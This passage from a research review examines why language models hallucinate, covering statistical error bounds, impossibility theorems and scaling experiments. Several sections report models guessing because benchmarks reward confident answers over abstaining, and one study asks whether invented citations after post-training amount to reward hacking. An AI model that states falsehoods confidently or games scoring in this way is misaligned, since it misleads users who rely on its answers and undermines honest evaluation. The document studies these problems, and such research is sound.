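| Always answers "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | none | 0% |

A large δ removes the guarantee that a model will err, but it doesn't make the model right.

### Calibration before and after post-training

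Pretraining tends to make δ small because it adjusts a base model to reduce its loss on real text. Suppose the responses above the cutoff make up 80% of real text but only 70% of the model's output, so that δ is 0.1. Raising the probabilities of all those responses by the same small factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the loss. The researchers show that the loss changes with this factor at a rate of exactly δ. If δ is not zero, an adjustment of this kind would still reduce the loss, so a network flexible enough to make it will end pretraining with δ close to zero.

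OpenAI's preprint supports this with a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before post-training with reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but afterwards they matched less closely. The evidence is indirect because, as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, calibration on multiple-choice questions is not the same as calibration of free text.

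Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar change in four families of small open models. Moon measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions as the average probability a model gave its chosen answers minus its accuracy. Overconfidence was about nine percentage points higher after the models trained on people's or programs' preferences between answers than after the previous stage, in which they imitated good answers.

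These changes can be good or bad, because "calibration" has two meanings here. A model that declines questions which ordinary text would answer has a large δ, which is desirable if it would otherwise have been wrong. But if a model's confidence no longer tracks its accuracy, it is less able to judge when to decline. Ideally, post-training would move probability from wrong answers to "I don't know" and preserve the model's ability to estimate its chance of being right.

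### The bound for arbitrary facts

For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the preprint gives a more specific result. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. With N training examples, at least 99% of the time:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the number of facts seen exactly once divided by N, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364. With a singleton rate of 0.20, a hundred million training examples and δ = 0, the calculation is:

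0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

So a calibrated base model would answer at least 18% of birthday questions wrongly. The third term allows for chance and matters when N is small. With a million examples the minimum is only 7.7%, and with 100,000 the formula gives no minimum.

Kalai and colleagues use the same constants in *Nature*. The supplement shows that the exact expression is 6 ln(300N), or about 34.2 + 6 ln N, and that they rounded 34.2 up to 35.

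The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, not the share of distinct facts. Suppose ten training examples mention birthdays, eight of them Einstein's and one each for two obscure people. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though two of the three birthdays appear only once. The error rate is also weighted by how often each question comes up. The bound doesn't imply that the model will get the two obscure birthdays wrong, since it may have memorized both. Singletons matter because they indicate how many other birthdays are missing from the training text, which the model must guess.

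The proof depends on the training data carrying no information about answers they don't contain. The researchers can therefore treat the missing answers as if they were chosen after training. No training method can do better than chance on such answers, so the bound holds for a network of any size and any amount of computation.

The supplement also describes a program that comes close to the minimum. It memorizes every answer in the training data. On other questions it abstains at the rate found in real text and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the birthday example its error rate would be at most 20.1%. Real networks don't retain all of their training data, so they can do worse. More parameters can bring a base model closer to the minimum, but only more data can lower the minimum. Experiments largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and errors, according to Kalai and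 colleagues.

### How fast more data would lower the minimum

None of these proofs shows how quickly the singleton rate falls as training data grow. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the papers. Suppose the i-th fact in an endless list is mentioned with frequency proportional to i^(−s), so a few facts are very common and most are rare. After N mentions, the training data probably include roughly the first N^(1/s) facts. The remaining facts then account for a share of future mentions roughly proportional to N^(−(s−1)/s).

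| s | Data needed to halve the unseen share | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

With s = 1.25, the minimum error rate falls as a power law with b = 0.2, in the amount of training data rather than in time. This power law has no error floor, but lowering the rate from 20% to 5% would take about a thousand times as much text. Kalai and Vempala consider training data that might include the entire web, which could not then supply a thousand times more.

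They also observe that when frequencies follow a pattern like this, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows. This is consistent with the table, because the share of distinct facts that are singletons can stay the same while singletons make up a shrinking share of all mentions.

The result is very sensitive to s, and nobody has measured s for the facts people ask chatbots about. People may also ask about rare facts more or less often than ordinary text mentions them. If most questions concern well-known things, the error rate will be lower than the singleton rate suggests.

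### Errors that a better model can avoid

Some errors come from a model that is too simple for its task. The researchers' example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model cannot tell them apart. The proof gives an error rate of at least 50% on this task, and no amount of data would help. A model that takes in the whole sentence can use the opening pronoun to choose the right ending.

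Letter-counting errors, which arise because models handle text in chunks, are of the same kind. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### Questions that stay unanswerable

A base model's minimum error rate does not apply to a complete system. The preprint describes a program that uses a question-and-answer database to look up facts such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator to do sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Its δ is very large because it declines many questions that are answered in ordinary text.

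No system can answer every question. Some facts are unavailable, such as a birthday that nobody has published, and neither a larger model nor a web search will find them. Other questions require infeasible amounts of computation, such as those that involve decrypting a securely encrypted message without the key. Still others are ambiguous. If someone asks about "phones" and means landlines, a model that answers about cellphones makes a mistake. It could not have told from the question which kind was meant, but it could have asked the person to clarify.

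These questions limit accuracy, but they don't force a model to state falsehoods. Recognizing them doesn't always require a larger model either. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a small model that knows no Māori can decline, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training only partly teaches models to abstain, because of how developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right therefore earns q points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right, even if the model is picking a random birthday and has a one in 365 chance.

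"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential tests, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, a test of programming. Nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some hallucinations can earn 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and model versions, so they may end up selecting models that guess.

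OpenAI's figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show what an accuracy ranking leaves out. The last two columns can be calculated from the first three.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Answered-error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | −4 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than the more cautious model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order. OpenAI released the more cautious model anyway, so accuracy rankings evidently don't prevent a developer from reducing errors.

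### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the prompt. To encourage a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t, the test deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, or 3 points for t = 0.75. (The preprint gives 2 points, which contradicts its own formula.) Giving t points for each abstention and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

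To test the idea, they ran four leading models on SimpleQA with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results for prompts that did not mention scoring. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published accuracies and net scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
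|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised every model's score by 3 to 12 points out of 100. It also helped slightly when the prompt told the models that only correct answers counted, but there the researchers changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

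Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. The models' net scores were 3 to 20 points higher when the prompt mentioned the 1-point deduction. In all but one case, the models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they did not abstain enough. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which shows that they were overconfident and would have done better by declining every question.

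Smaller models may not respond to the stated threshold at all. Moon gave 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters questions with thresholds in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with the answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one.

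To test whether the models had simply misjudged their chances of being right, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. Their decisions still barely changed with the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the rule and 1 means following it exactly. Models can therefore abstain more often because of a prompt's wording, without weighing the risks.

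### Objections to the incentive account

According to a Live Science article, penalties would reduce errors, but companies probably wouldn't want the result, because people would abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. In the article, 30% is a conservative estimate based on OpenAI's analysis, but the preprint contains no estimate for everyday questions, and its 20% figure for birthdays is hypothetical. The article's other objection, that estimating uncertainty requires more computation, is better founded, because the safeguard in the *Nature* experiment has to generate two answers and compare them instead of generating just one.

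In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) raise a more basic objection. They argue that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, only continue patterns in text and have no internal sense of what they know. On this view, better incentives can change a model's style but cannot teach it when to abstain. In their own experiments, an external program prevented all false answers by checking claims against a structured database and blocking unsupported ones. Such a program can only confirm what its database contains, so it gains reliability by giving up coverage, like the question-and-answer program in OpenAI's preprint.

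Later measurements conflict with the claim that models have no usable sense of their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, made far fewer errors when its confidence was high, with a correlation of −0.97 between confidence and error rate across 14 confidence levels. Its confidence also predicted when it would abstain. But its threshold for answering was low, since it was as likely to answer as to abstain at 39% confidence.

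It is harder to establish whether scoring causes the guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about court cases, science and medicine. The share of responses that a language-model judge classified as containing invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. The post-trained models invented far more citations when asked for sources, which fits the idea that training had rewarded answers that looked well supported. But Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise the rate most where the incentive to invent was greatest, and it did not. Models that had only learned to follow instructions might behave the same way, so his answer is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

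Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) made such a change on a small scale in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 504 questions with penalties for wrong answers. Matching the penalty to the threshold in the prompt gave no consistent advantage over a fixed penalty, though such a short training run is weak evidence about what a large developer could achieve. They had more success with a separate component that learned to judge the original model's answers and withhold doubtful ones. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, it let through more answers on the trivia test TriviaQA (30.9% instead of 20.2%), and a smaller share of them was wrong (14.5% instead of 23.0%). On another question set, NQ-Open, the component scored worse than a program that never answers.

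## Proofs from computability and from breadth of output, and the replies

The proofs about base models assume that the model is calibrated and that some facts follow no pattern. Two other families of proofs need neither assumption. One uses computability theory to show that every language model must be wrong about something. The other shows that a program that learns only from true statements often cannot both avoid false statements and remain able to produce every true one.

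### Constructing answers that defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a "formal world" in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f. The function is computable, meaning that a program could work out any of its answers in finite time. A model hallucinates if no amount of training on examples of f makes it answer every question correctly.

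Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Take a list of models and a list of questions, both of which may be endless. (Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model.) Write all the answers in a table, then define the correct answer to question 1 as anything other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as anything other than model 2's, and so on. Here is an invented version with three models, in which every answer is a number:

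| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 2 | 9 |
| Model B | 5 | **1** | 9 |
| Model C | 5 | 2 | **8** |
| Answers that defeat each model once | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Answers that defeat each model repeatedly | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Each correct answer in the fourth row is one more than the bold number in its column, so every model is wrong exactly once. Each correct answer in the last row is one more than the largest answer from the models considered for that question, which are A for question 1, A and B for question 2, and all three for question 3. If the table continued this way forever, the hundredth model would be wrong on every question from the hundredth onward, and every model would be wrong infinitely often.

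The construction works for any list of models that a program could generate. A single model is a list of one, so every computable model fails to reproduce at least one function.

The proof does not show that real facts resemble this function. The construction sets the correct answers to contradict the models, whereas the date of a battle does not depend on what a model answers. The proof also does not identify a question that all models get wrong. In the fourth row, two of the three models answer each question correctly, and a fourth model could get all three right.

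The proof also gives no error rate. The models in the fourth row are wrong a third of the time only because the table has three questions. With a million models and a million questions, each model could be right on all but one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless concludes from the version of the proof that yields infinitely many errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

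Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is also inevitable in the real world, because the formal world is part of it. They allow two exceptions. A model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and the theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the correct answers from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine or database.

"Hallucination is Inevitable" also lists tasks that are too long for current models, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100, there are about 10^30 strings. Adding layers doesn't help, because the model's computing time still grows more slowly with n than the number of strings does. The model can still avoid an error by declining the task.

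### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it by constructing a single set of correct answers on which every computable model fails infinitely often. No program can compute those answers, since such a program would be a model without errors. They object that users care about the probability of a wrong answer, and an infinite set of questions can have a very small probability.

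For example, suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from the 21st onward makes infinitely many errors, but the chance that a user asks one of those questions is about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that one training method can push the probability of error below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question. The training examples must have acceptable answers and come from the same distribution as users' later questions. The method is to memorize every example and return a blank for any other question. With enough examples, the memorized questions include nearly all those that users are likely to ask. Returning a blank amounts to abstaining, so the program never states a falsehood, but Suzuki and colleagues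 count a blank as a hallucination unless it happens to be an acceptable answer.

One can calculate in advance how many examples are enough only by knowing something about the length of the questions, such as that at least 99.9% of them have no more than 20 characters. The number of possible short questions is finite, so one can work out how many examples would cover the likely ones. Without such information, the error probability still eventually falls below any chosen level, but nobody can say beforehand how much data that will take.

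Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that no training method can do without this condition. For any method and any fixed number of examples m, there is a set of questions and answers on which the method's expected error is at least 50%. One such set consists of more than 2m equally likely questions whose answers follow no pattern. The m examples cover fewer than half of the questions and contain no information about the rest.

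The amount of data required can also be impractically large. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the data required must grow exponentially with question length if one assumes nothing about language. They don't think this much data is needed in practice, because real language has patterns that a model can use.

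The reply refutes the claim that diagonalization explains the errors people see in practice. It does not show that those errors will become negligible, because its guarantee holds only with data that no developer could collect.

### Generating valid text in the limit

Computer scientists call any set of strings a language, so the set of all true statements can count as one. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between a program and an opponent. The opponent secretly picks a language from a known, possibly infinite list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the program must produce a string from the language that the opponent has not yet revealed. The program gets no feedback on its answers. It wins if, after some finite number of steps, it never makes another mistake.

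Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one program can win for every countable list, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result was surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that identifying the language in such a game is impossible for most lists of interest. A program can therefore stop making errors without ever working out which statements are true in general, by limiting its output to narrower and narrower parts of the language.

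### The trade between validity and breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether the retreat is necessary. They call a program consistent if, with enough training, it produces only valid strings. It has breadth if, with enough training, it can produce every valid string it has not already seen. Their extreme example of consistency without breadth is a model that outputs only "I am a language model", which is always true but almost useless.

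*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, gives a more instructive example. Each candidate language consists of all whole numbers from some starting point upward, except for one that contains every whole number, including the negative ones. A program that has seen 12, 7 and 30 can safely output 31, because 31 belongs to every candidate that is still possible. If it always outputs one more than the largest number so far, it never makes a mistake, but its output never indicates whether 6 is valid.

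A program with breadth would have to decide whether 6 is in the language, and an opponent can exploit that. The opponent reveals more numbers above 7 until the program rules out 6, which it must eventually do because the language might start at 7. The opponent then reveals 6, followed by more numbers above it, until the program rules out 5, and so on. If this never ends, the language contains every whole number, and the program has wrongly ruled out valid numbers infinitely many times.

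Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the same conflict arises for every list whose languages cannot be identified. Their first proof covered programs that write one token at a time, including language models connected to other software, and the follow-up extended it to all programs. The task is easier if the program may miss a finite number of valid strings, but it is still impossible for some quite simple lists of languages.

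Under these strict definitions, a model fails the consistency test if it has any chance, however small, of producing a false sentence, so the theorem gives no error rate.

The trade-off between avoiding errors and breadth looks milder when breadth is measured as a share of the language. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) notes that the share covered by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program can shrink to zero. But *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) reports that a better program eventually makes no errors and still covers at least half of any language on a countable list, with the strings ranked in a fixed order. It misses the other half only because the opponent can reveal those strings first. Even a program that knew the language from the start could not guarantee more, so by this measure avoiding errors does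 not reduce breadth. With nine outputs per turn, the guarantee rises to 90%.

The loss of breadth reappears when one measures coverage region by region. Kleinberg and Wei show that for some lists, any program that stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions of the language almost entirely uncovered. A model could then cover half of all truths and still produce almost none of the truths on some topics.

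### Errors, abstention and feedback

Allowing a program to keep making errors does not always let it cover more of a language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) constructs a collection of languages for which a program can stop making errors but covers a vanishing share of the language, and no permitted error rate, even 100%, improves the coverage. Such collections contain too many languages to number 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the guarantee of one-half does not apply to them.

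A system can avoid errors by abstaining, but it then answers fewer questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that the real question is how many inputs an error-free system can answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates the loss in a simulation of a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Cutting that rate to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. This is not a fixed limit, because a model whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply would discard fewer correct answers.

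Labeled falsehoods remove the conflict. In the example with whole numbers, a program given 7 as a valid example and 6 as an invalid one can identify where the language starts. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that consistency and breadth are compatible for every countable list when the program receives both valid and invalid examples. They see this as support for post-training, in which people mark some outputs as wrong. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, as the labels come to cover every possible statement, and developers can label only a tiny fraction of them.

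A limited number of questions to an outside authority helps less. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) proves that if a program can eventually generate only valid strings with a fixed number of such questions, another program can do so with none. Such questions can still reduce the amount of training data needed. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (2026) describes a program for finite lists of candidates that asks about a string that one remaining candidate includes and another excludes, so each answer eliminates at least one.

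### Limits of automatic detection

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study whether another program could catch a model's errors. Their detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model ever produces a falsehood. They prove that this is possible only for lists whose languages can be identified.

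The whole-number game again shows why. Suppose a model outputs every whole number. The opponent reveals numbers from 7 upward until the detector decides that the model hallucinates, then reveals 6, and repeats the trick with 5. The detector raises false alarms forever about a model that is always right. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the multiples of an unknown number, but a detector can succeed there, because the smallest number revealed eventually gives the answer away.)

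Detection becomes possible for every countable list when the detector is given labeled falsehoods as well as truths. The impossibility result also concerns judging everything a model might produce, rather than checking a single claim against a reliable source.

Xu and colleagues derive from their theorem that no model can eliminate all its hallucinations by checking its own work. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related proof by Banerjee and colleagues, who link self-detection to the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. Both results rule out a perfect checker but leave open the possibility of one that is right in nearly every case.

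Detectors that rely on the model's confidence have a more practical weakness. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) proves for a broad class of models that misleading correlations in the training data can make a model confident about cases it has never seen. For example, if most people with a certain surname in the training text come from one country, a model may confidently assign that nationality to someone with the same surname who isn't in the text, and no fixed confidence threshold would then catch the error.

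### What the theorems imply about scale

Only the singleton bound gives a minimum error rate that researchers might be able to estimate for a real model, and it applies to base models. The 50% error rate in the no-free-lunch theorem is for a worst case constructed to defeat the training method. The other impossibility results are compatible with an error rate of either one in ten or one in a billion.

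| Theorem | Main assumptions | Number | Effect of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonalization (Xu and colleagues) | Computable model, correct answers constructed to contradict it | None | None |
| Negligible errors (Suzuki and colleagues) | Acceptable training answers, examples distributed like users' questions | Any error rate above zero | More data lowers the rate, but the worst case needs exponentially more for longer questions |
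| No free lunch (Suzuki and colleagues) | No limit on question length, no pattern in the answers | At least 50% expected error in the worst case | None, since every fixed amount of data has a worst case |
| Validity against breadth (Kalavasis and colleagues) | True examples only, languages that cannot be identified | None | None, but labeled falsehoods remove the conflict |
| Ranked coverage (Kleinberg and Wei) | Countable list, one output per example | Half of the language covered | More outputs per example raise the share |
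| Detection (Karbasi and colleagues) | True examples only, languages that cannot be identified | None | None, but labeled falsehoods make detection possible |
| Singleton bound (Kalai and Vempala) | Calibrated base model, facts without a pattern | Roughly the share of facts seen once | More data can lower it, more parameters cannot |

None of these results depends on how much a model can store, but limited storage can also cause errors. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves that when memory is limited, the most efficient strategy is to be confident about some falsehoods rather than to abstain.

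## Controlled experiments: what more parameters, data and reasoning do to factual error

The proofs do not establish how often real models err. Researchers have measured the effect of scaling by training models on known sets of facts, comparing small and large versions of the same model, and varying how long a model reasons before it answers. More parameters reduce most kinds of factual error, but some far more than others.

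### Rare facts and the number of parameters

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy depends on the number of training documents about a fact. They counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the trivia questions that had about ten such documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third of the documents in a sample that the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

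People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, so those questions do not seem to be inherently harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data, so how often a fact appears in the training text probably causes much of the difference in accuracy between common and rare facts.

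Larger models did better on rare facts, but the gains were slow. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, each tenfold increase in BLOOM's size added about the same number of percentage points. Kandpal and colleagues extended that line and estimated that matching people would take more than 10^18 parameters, millions of times as many as BLOOM had, though the paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times lower. The estimate now looks too pessimistic because Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of SimpleQA correctly, although those are different questions. Five times as much training data usually brought only small gains, and separately collected datasets covered mostly the same facts.

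Allen-Zhu and Li later measured storage directly in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) by training models on controlled sets of facts. The models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits and calculates that an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits if it could be any year since 1500. At 2 bits per parameter, four or five parameters could store that year, not counting the institution's name. But models achieve 2 bits per parameter under ideal training, and training on a fact that appears once on an obscure page is far from ideal.

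Li also tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy again rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in size. Li's explanation is that larger models memorize less popular facts, and that there are more and more facts as popularity falls. Newer models knew hardly more than older ones of the same size. The gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from zero, even though small models have been catching up quickly on reasoning tests.

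The fit with size results partly from Li's decision to drop questions that a weaker reference model had answered correctly and a stronger one had not. The results show that knowledge of rare facts grows slowly with size, but because the scoring counts only correct answers, they don't show whether models give false answers or abstain when they don't know a fact.

### Errors on facts that a model has read

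A model can get a fact wrong because the fact was missing from its training data or because the model failed to learn it. To separate these causes, Hron, Culp and colleagues (*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, 2024) trained models with between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on a database of simple statements. Each statement had a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "track" and the name of a song, and appeared once per pass through the data.

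On the smallest dataset, about 6.5 million facts, the largest and longest-trained model got about 5% of its training facts wrong. Reaching that rate took more than 20 passes through the data, when developers normally make only one or a few, and a model about ten times as large as the usual rule for dividing a training budget recommends. The error rate fell to about 1.5% when the researchers had the model always choose its most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. But the model then produced fewer of the correct answers to questions with several, such as the names of a paper's authors. No model's error rate fell below 50% on facts absent from its training data.

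For a model of a given size, adding facts raised the error rate because there was more to memorize. A larger body of ordinary text also repeats the same facts more often in different words, so this result applies mainly to facts that rarely recur. The models were also tiny by current standards.

Hron and colleagues then trained detectors to flag each model's errors and concluded that larger models' errors are harder to detect. They scored the detectors on precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong answers that are flagged. This score depends on how common errors are, although they state that it does not. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If half of a model's answers are wrong, 94% of the flagged answers are errors. If only 5% are wrong, the same detector's figure is 46%. Larger models made fewer errors, so some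 of the apparent decline in detectability comes from their lower error rate. The experiment does not show how much comes from errors that are harder to recognize. Whatever the cause, a user who acts on the flags faces a larger share of false alarms with a larger model.

### A test of the singleton account

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction that a calibrated model invents more when more of its training facts appear only once. They used very simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the item before it. Each training example listed an actor, a co-star, and the film's title, director, genre and year. They repeated some films more than others to vary the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once, from 0% to 100%. As that rate rose, the share of generated lists that were false rose in a nearly straight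 line, from about 0% to about 50%.

The line lies below the singleton rate. The theory allows this because miscalibration lowers the minimum, and these models became less calibrated as singletons became more common. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot between types of model, so they present it as a tendency rather than a formula.

They also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. In language models trained further on short biographies, this cut hallucinations by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. This supports the theory's claim that a base model can produce fewer falsehoods if it is less calibrated, and it is a reason to doubt the common practice of removing all duplicates from training text. But the repetition mostly steers a model toward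 facts it has already learned well. It adds no new facts, so it should not improve answers about facts missing from the training text.

### Recognizing a subject and knowing its details

Models often learn that something exists before they learn much about it. Li's example is Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

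Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, measured the two kinds of knowledge separately in 25 models. Their program picks a random subject from the database Wikidata and asks each model for a short overview that includes three particular facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. It first checks whether the response matches a description of the subject, and checks the three facts only if it does.

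When open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters did not abstain, an average of 55% of their responses described the wrong thing, compared with 12% for the larger proprietary models. The difference in the rate of wrong facts was smaller, at about 52% versus 27%. The proprietary models' sizes are undisclosed, and they differ from the open models in many other ways, so comparisons within a model family are more informative about the effect of scale.

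| Model | Parameters | Abstained | Wrong subject | Wrong or missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 31% | 44% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 38% | 11% | 27% |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 39% | 23% | 42% |

Both families show the same pattern. The test probably exaggerates it, though, because a model is asked about a subject's details only after it has recognized the subject. Small models recognize mainly famous subjects, while large ones also recognize obscure subjects, whose details are harder. The measure also counts omitted facts as errors, so it overstates the number of false statements. The automatic checks agreed with human judges 79% of the time on subjects and 88% on facts.

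### Requests that rest on a falsehood

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfill. Some asked for the impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named plausible software that does not exist, such as a Rust package called "serde_ultra". The researchers counted an error if a model wrote the code anyway, even with a warning. Two-thirds of the errors came with no warning.

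| Model size | Impossible tasks | Plausible but nonexistent items | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion and over | 32% | 61% | 85% |

This difference makes sense given how models learn. Textbooks and web pages repeatedly explain why certain tasks are impossible, so a larger model can learn the reason. But no page explains that "serde_ultra" does not exist, so a model has to infer this from having no memory of the package, which is hard to distinguish from having forgotten a real one.

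The table cannot isolate the effect of size, because the small models date from 2023 and 2024 and the large ones from 2025 and 2026. Dasu and colleagues also ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form that may have made them less accurate. For nonexistent items, the correlation between size and error was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.059).

The two gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI trained both in the same way. Both had an overall error rate of 46%. The larger model did slightly better on impossible tasks (26% against 30%) and no better on nonexistent items (80% against 79%). The largest model in the study, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 671 billion parameters, did worse overall than a model with 32 billion. Wording also affected the error rate, which was 64% for requests for "internal docs" and 44% for those phrased as a quick question.

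On 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, the models wrongly refused once in 1,547 responses, so excessive caution was not the reason for any of this, and they had plenty of room to refuse more often.

### Do errors compound faster in larger models?

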